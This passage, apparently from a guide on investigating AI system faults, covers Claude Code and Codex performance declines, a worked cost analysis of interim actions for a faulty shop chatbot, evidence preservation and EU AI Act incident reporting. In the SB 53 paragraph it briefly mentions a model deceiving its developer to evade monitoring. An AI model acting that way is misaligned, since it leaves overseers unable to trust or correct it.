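Cherny at first recommended higher effort and closed the issue. Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had changed the behaviour in her team's tests. According to VibecodeHQ, someone then asked whether Anthropic knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, and Cherny said it did not. Anthropic later said the bug that cleared old reasoning had been live since 26 March, before Cherny's first reply, which shows that a company's sincere denial doesn't rule out faults it hasn't noticed.

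In late April, Anthropic published an account that confirmed the complaint that Claude Code had become worse for some users in March. The account also supported part of the suspicion about reasoning, since the lower effort default reduced reasoning and the clearing bug discarded it. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

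The confirmed causes don't explain the analysis's figures very well. All three date from 4 March or later, and files read per edit had already fallen below 3 by then. The 16 April length limit came after the data ended, and the clearing bug overlapped with only the last week of data. The effort default could have contributed in March, but not in sessions that noxa had already set to maximum effort.

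The February decline may have come from adaptive thinking, the change in Vanik's work, or both. It may also have come from a fault in the model or its servers. One Hacker News user reported getting useless "simplest fix" answers more often from Opus 4.6 through Copilot, a different company's harness, which would suggest the cause lies outside Claude Code. But this is a single anecdote, and Anthropic says it checked its servers and found nothing wrong.

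The analysis included a request that Anthropic report the number of reasoning tokens in every response, even when the reasoning text is hidden. Customers could then log this number to measure a drop in reasoning directly, and compare sessions on the same task with different settings to find the cause.

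## Acting before the cause is known and closing a case

An investigation can take weeks, and people usually keep using the system throughout. The team has to decide how to run the system before anyone knows what is wrong. Later, the team has to decide when to stop investigating, sometimes without having found a cause.

### What to do in the meantime

Suppose two of the shop's customers report that the chatbot cancelled orders they wanted to keep. The chatbot could have done this, because someone switched on the cancellation tool without updating the risk assessment. But the customers may have pressed the wrong button on the website instead. The team expects it will take three days to find out.

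Until then it can wait, warn customers, restrict the chatbot by switching off the tool, roll back to February's version, or shut the chatbot down. Suppose the team puts the chance that the chatbot is at fault at 30%. If it is, the team expects 20 wrong cancellations a day at $60 each, or $3,600 over the three days. The expected cost of each option is then

cost of the action + 0.3 × $3,600 × share of the harm that continues.

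| Action | Cost of the action | Share of the harm that continues | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | 100% | $1,080 |
| Warn customers to check their orders | $100 | 50% | $640 |
| Switch off the cancellation tool | $300 | 0% | $300 |
| Roll back to February's version | $900 | 20% | $1,116 |
| Shut down the chatbot | $6,900 | 0% | $6,900 |

The $300 pays staff to handle about 25 genuine cancellations a day by hand. The rollback loses a month of improvements and may not help, since February's version could have the same fault. A shutdown sends about 3,400 chats to human agents at $2 per chat.

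Switching off the tool has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a fault is above about 11%. Between 6% and 11%, a warning is better, and below 6% the team should wait. The estimate of 30% could therefore be 20% or 50% without changing the decision.

A short delay can be worthwhile if it might settle the matter. Someone could check within an hour whether the chatbot called the cancellation tool in those two sessions. Waiting that hour has an expected cost of 0.3 × $50 = $15.

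A small chance of severe harm can change the decision. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that the chatbot is showing customers each other's addresses, and that this would cost the shop $200,000. That adds $8,000 to the expected cost of every option that leaves the chatbot able to read customer records, which makes shutting it down the cheapest option considered so far. Blocking its access to those records might cost even less. Some harms, such as injuries, are hard to price, so it makes sense to stop those first and estimate their cost later.

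Whether to act before the cause is known depends partly on how easily the harm and the remedy can be undone. The shop can usually reinstate a cancelled order, but it can't take back an address that has been disclosed. Switching a tool off and on again takes a minute, whereas a rollback may be hard to undo if the newer version stored customers' data in a different format. Teams can take a quick partial step while they prepare a slower one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began the full rollback. If a remedy causes little disruption, a team may not need proof before using it, as with Anthropic's precautionary rollback on Sonnet 4.

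Every temporary measure needs an owner and a review date. Otherwise the cancellation tool may still be off a year later, when nobody remembers why.

### Saving the evidence before the repair

Repairs often destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, a rollback can overwrite the settings that caused the fault, and a provider may deactivate the model that produced the bad replies, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

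Before the shop's team switches off the cancellation tool, it should save:

- both customers' sessions in full, including tool calls, and a random sample of other sessions from the same days
- the tool's description and the rest of the configuration, using the earlier list for reconstructing the system
- the history of both orders and the website's record of button clicks, which could support the rival explanation
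- the exact time of the switch-off, so that later comparisons put each session in the right group

The team should also suspend automatic deletion of the logs. If possible, it should keep a working copy of the faulty version where customers can't reach it, so that it can run new tests, which logs alone don't allow. All this might take half an hour. If the chatbot is giving out addresses, the team should cut off its access first, then copy the logs before restarting anything.

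Sidhu and colleagues recommend also preserving records of the organisational context, such as design changes made after release, oversight arrangements and approvals. The logs can show that the chatbot called the cancellation tool, while the approval record may show whether anyone had considered requiring the customer to confirm. Sidhu and colleagues also note that evidence about AI incidents is often spread across several companies. That same day, the shop should therefore ask its model provider and courier to keep their records.

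### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some of this compulsory for providers of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, such systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop's chatbot would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but a program that ranks job applicants could.

Article 72 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must use it to actively collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use the product, so merely waiting for complaints would not be enough.

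Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give the maximum time as 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. These periods start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

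Suppose an employer tells a software company on 1 June that the company's program for ranking job applicants has been marking down women who took maternity leave. The company confirms the pattern but doesn't know whether the cause is its latest model or a change to the application form. If this breaches EU equality law, the company has to report it at once, and by 16 June at the latest. It can't wait for a diagnosis, because a link between the program and the breach is already reasonably likely. The EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, with a full one to follow.

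The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, however, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by retraining the ranking model to see whether the pattern disappears. The article doesn't require the provider to wait for permission after informing them.

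The wording is less clear about an emergency rollback, which is a corrective action but can also destroy evidence. A provider that keeps a copy of the faulty version and tells the authority before rolling back should comply under either reading.

The European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, early reports cover what went wrong and the likely cause, while the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. They also point out that the template includes an incident's end date but doesn't define it. The date could be when the provider fixed the system or when the harm stopped, which may be months apart.

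The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Assuming that the reporting duty has also been postponed would be risky for a provider that hasn't checked the amended text.

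Even when these duties apply, they will miss many suspected faults because they don't cover near misses. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, goes a little further. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated occurrences of one failure should count as one incident or many. This matters when a fault does a little harm to each of many people, since no single case may look serious.

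### OpenAI's Codex investigation

Around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, a growing number of users complained publicly that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was performing worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, by Tibo and the Codex team (2025), reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics gave immediate evidence of a problem. OpenAI still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time that autumn.

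OpenAI announced its plan a week before it published the results on 31 October. It began by improving the `/feedback` command, which let users label a result as good, bad or a bug and add a description. The company could then trace a reported conversation through its systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. Engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, with another 80 to follow. Sixty on-off switches allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, so removing them made the system much easier to reason about. But if one of those flags had been causing trouble, removing it could have fixed the problem while hiding its cause. Tibo doesn't report whether any of them made a difference.

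A dedicated team then spent Monday to Friday proposing explanations and testing them one by one, until it had rejected each explanation or fixed the problem it found.

| Suspect | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older servers | Evaluations on each type of hardware, and a model of user retention | Slightly worse results; OpenAI withdrew the servers |
| Compaction (summarising long conversations) | User reports and evaluations | Performance fell with each additional compaction; OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning |
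| File editing | User reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted and recreated the file; OpenAI planned limits on risky edits |
| Slow tasks | Latency figures and individual sessions | No general slowdown, but the model sometimes retried with longer and longer time limits |
| Restrictions on which tokens the model may choose | Reports of replies that changed language mid-sentence | A bug in under 0.25% of sessions; a fix was on its way |
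| The interface that passes requests to the model | Review of over 100 code changes, and comparison of the tokens sent over several months | Two extra line breaks, which OpenAI judged harmless |
| Codex versions from 0.40 onwards | Evaluations | No decline |
| Web search, and two months of prompt changes | Evaluations | Rejected as causes |
| Errors in setting the working folder | Frequency of the errors | No change |

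The retention analysis examined how the hourly share of users who kept using Codex varied with the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. With so many factors, one is likely to look important by chance. The evidence that the older servers were part of the problem is stronger because direct evaluations also found slightly worse results on them.

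Compaction may have made Codex seem worse even to people whose model hadn't changed. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the rest and continues from the summary. The summary loses details, and a second compaction summarises a summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so more people would have run into this problem over time. Users were also connecting more outside tools, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

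The team acted on partial evidence when the downsides of acting were small. It lost some capacity by withdrawing the older servers, and it issued a warning that advised people to start new conversations when they could.

OpenAI reported finding no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline. It attributed the reports to a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. That is plausible, but OpenAI gives almost no effect sizes except for the language bug, so readers can't tell how many of the complaints these causes explain. OpenAI kept a permanent team working on Codex's performance in real use.

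### The slowdown that the investigation missed

Ten weeks later, an outside developer found another fault. Fitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that it had been in Codex since version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's release notes list the responsible change under version 0.44.0, so the starting version is uncertain, but both versions predate the investigation.

The fault slowed down programs that Codex ran on the user's computer:

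1. Many programs load shared libraries, such as code for fast mathematics or for graphics processors (GPUs). On some computers, a setting called `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` (or `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH` on a Mac) specifies where to find them.
2. An attacker can misuse these settings to make a program load malicious code. OpenAI therefore had Codex delete them as it started up.
3. Programs that Codex launched, such as Python, inherited its settings and so no longer had the library locations.
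4. Some of these programs then used slower libraries, or ran on the ordinary processor instead of the GPU, without any error message.

As a basic test, Fitch printed the setting in a normal terminal and again from inside Codex. The two should have matched, but inside Codex the setting was empty. A benchmark of matrix calculations took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of about 11. Fitch also reports GPU tasks running 100 to 300 times slower, but doesn't give the timings behind that range.

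Fitch opened an issue on the project's GitHub page on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed that the missing settings had caused slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked Fitch for the investigation. OpenAI explained in the note attached to the fix that it had added the protection as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

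The evidence for this cause is strong, but the fault affected only some users and explains only some complaints. Fitch refers to "a subset of users", and neither Fitch nor OpenAI gives a number. Users whose programs didn't depend on these settings would not have noticed the fault. It also can't explain complaints from before the affected release, or replies that switched to Korean.

Fitch makes broader claims in a longer version of the account, including that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks and left without finding a root cause. OpenAI says it worked intensively for about a week and found several smaller causes. OpenAI's October conclusion could still be right, since a fault that severely affected a minority of users needn't explain a general decline.

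In its October tests, OpenAI evaluated every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the change. These tests could have revealed the fault, but only if they ran programs that relied on the deleted settings, and they probably didn't. The improved feedback command traced reports to OpenAI's own servers, but the fault was on the user's machine. Engineers running a debugging build of Codex couldn't have reproduced the fault, because the protection was active only in release builds.

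The deleted settings may have caused some of the retries reported in the October findings. Users had complained of slow tasks, and OpenAI found sessions in which the model kept retrying with longer time limits. OpenAI attributed this to the model's persistence, but a calculation that takes eleven times as long as usual would also run into time limits. Repeating a few of those sessions on the user's own setup, with and without the settings, would have tested this explanation.

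### What a closing report should state

A team can reasonably close a case without finding a cause when further work probably wouldn't be worth the effort. The closing report has to make clear how far the search went, so that readers don't assume there was nothing more to find.

For each explanation it tested, the team should report the versions and machines it used and how large an effect the test could have missed. Suppose OpenAI had run 500 coding tasks on each Codex version, with about 70% solved. Separate samples of that size would reliably detect only a drop of about eight percentage points or more, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A finding of "no decline" would then have meant that there was probably no decline larger than about eight points on the machines tested.

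The untested conditions are harder to list, because the team can't list conditions it hasn't thought of. The exposure table is a good place to start. The team can mark which of its users' operating systems, hardware, languages and habits its tests covered. For Codex, the untested conditions might have included computers that keep their libraries in unusual places.

The report also needs conditions for reopening the case, specific enough that someone who wasn't on the team could apply them. It should give separate dates for the repair and for the end of the harm. OpenAI merged the library fix on 9 January, but anyone who kept an older version of Codex still had the fault. For the shop, the report on vague replies might read:

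> We closed this case on 15 May. The share of replies to delivery questions that cite the order fell from 90% in February to 70% in March. We found refused lookups, a missing status from the new courier, and an instruction to be brief. We had repaired all three by 10 April, and the weekly share has since been 88–91%. We rejected the model version of 2 March as the cause because the share was still 90% on 2–4 March, before the prompt changed. We did not test replies in Portuguese or conversations that customers resume after a day. Two employees still find the replies worse but can't give an example. We read 320 chats from before March and 320 from after the repairs, which gave us about an even chance of missing a rise in poor replies from 10% to 15%. We will reopen the case if the share is below 85% for two weeks running, if two people independently report the same specific failure, or if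 any reply contains another customer's data. We are keeping the March logs and a copy of the March system until November.

The team should send this to the people who complained, including the two who remain unconvinced, because they may recognise something about their own circumstances that the team didn't test. If OpenAI had stated in its October report that it tested only on machines with standard library locations, a developer with a different setup might have known where to look that same day.
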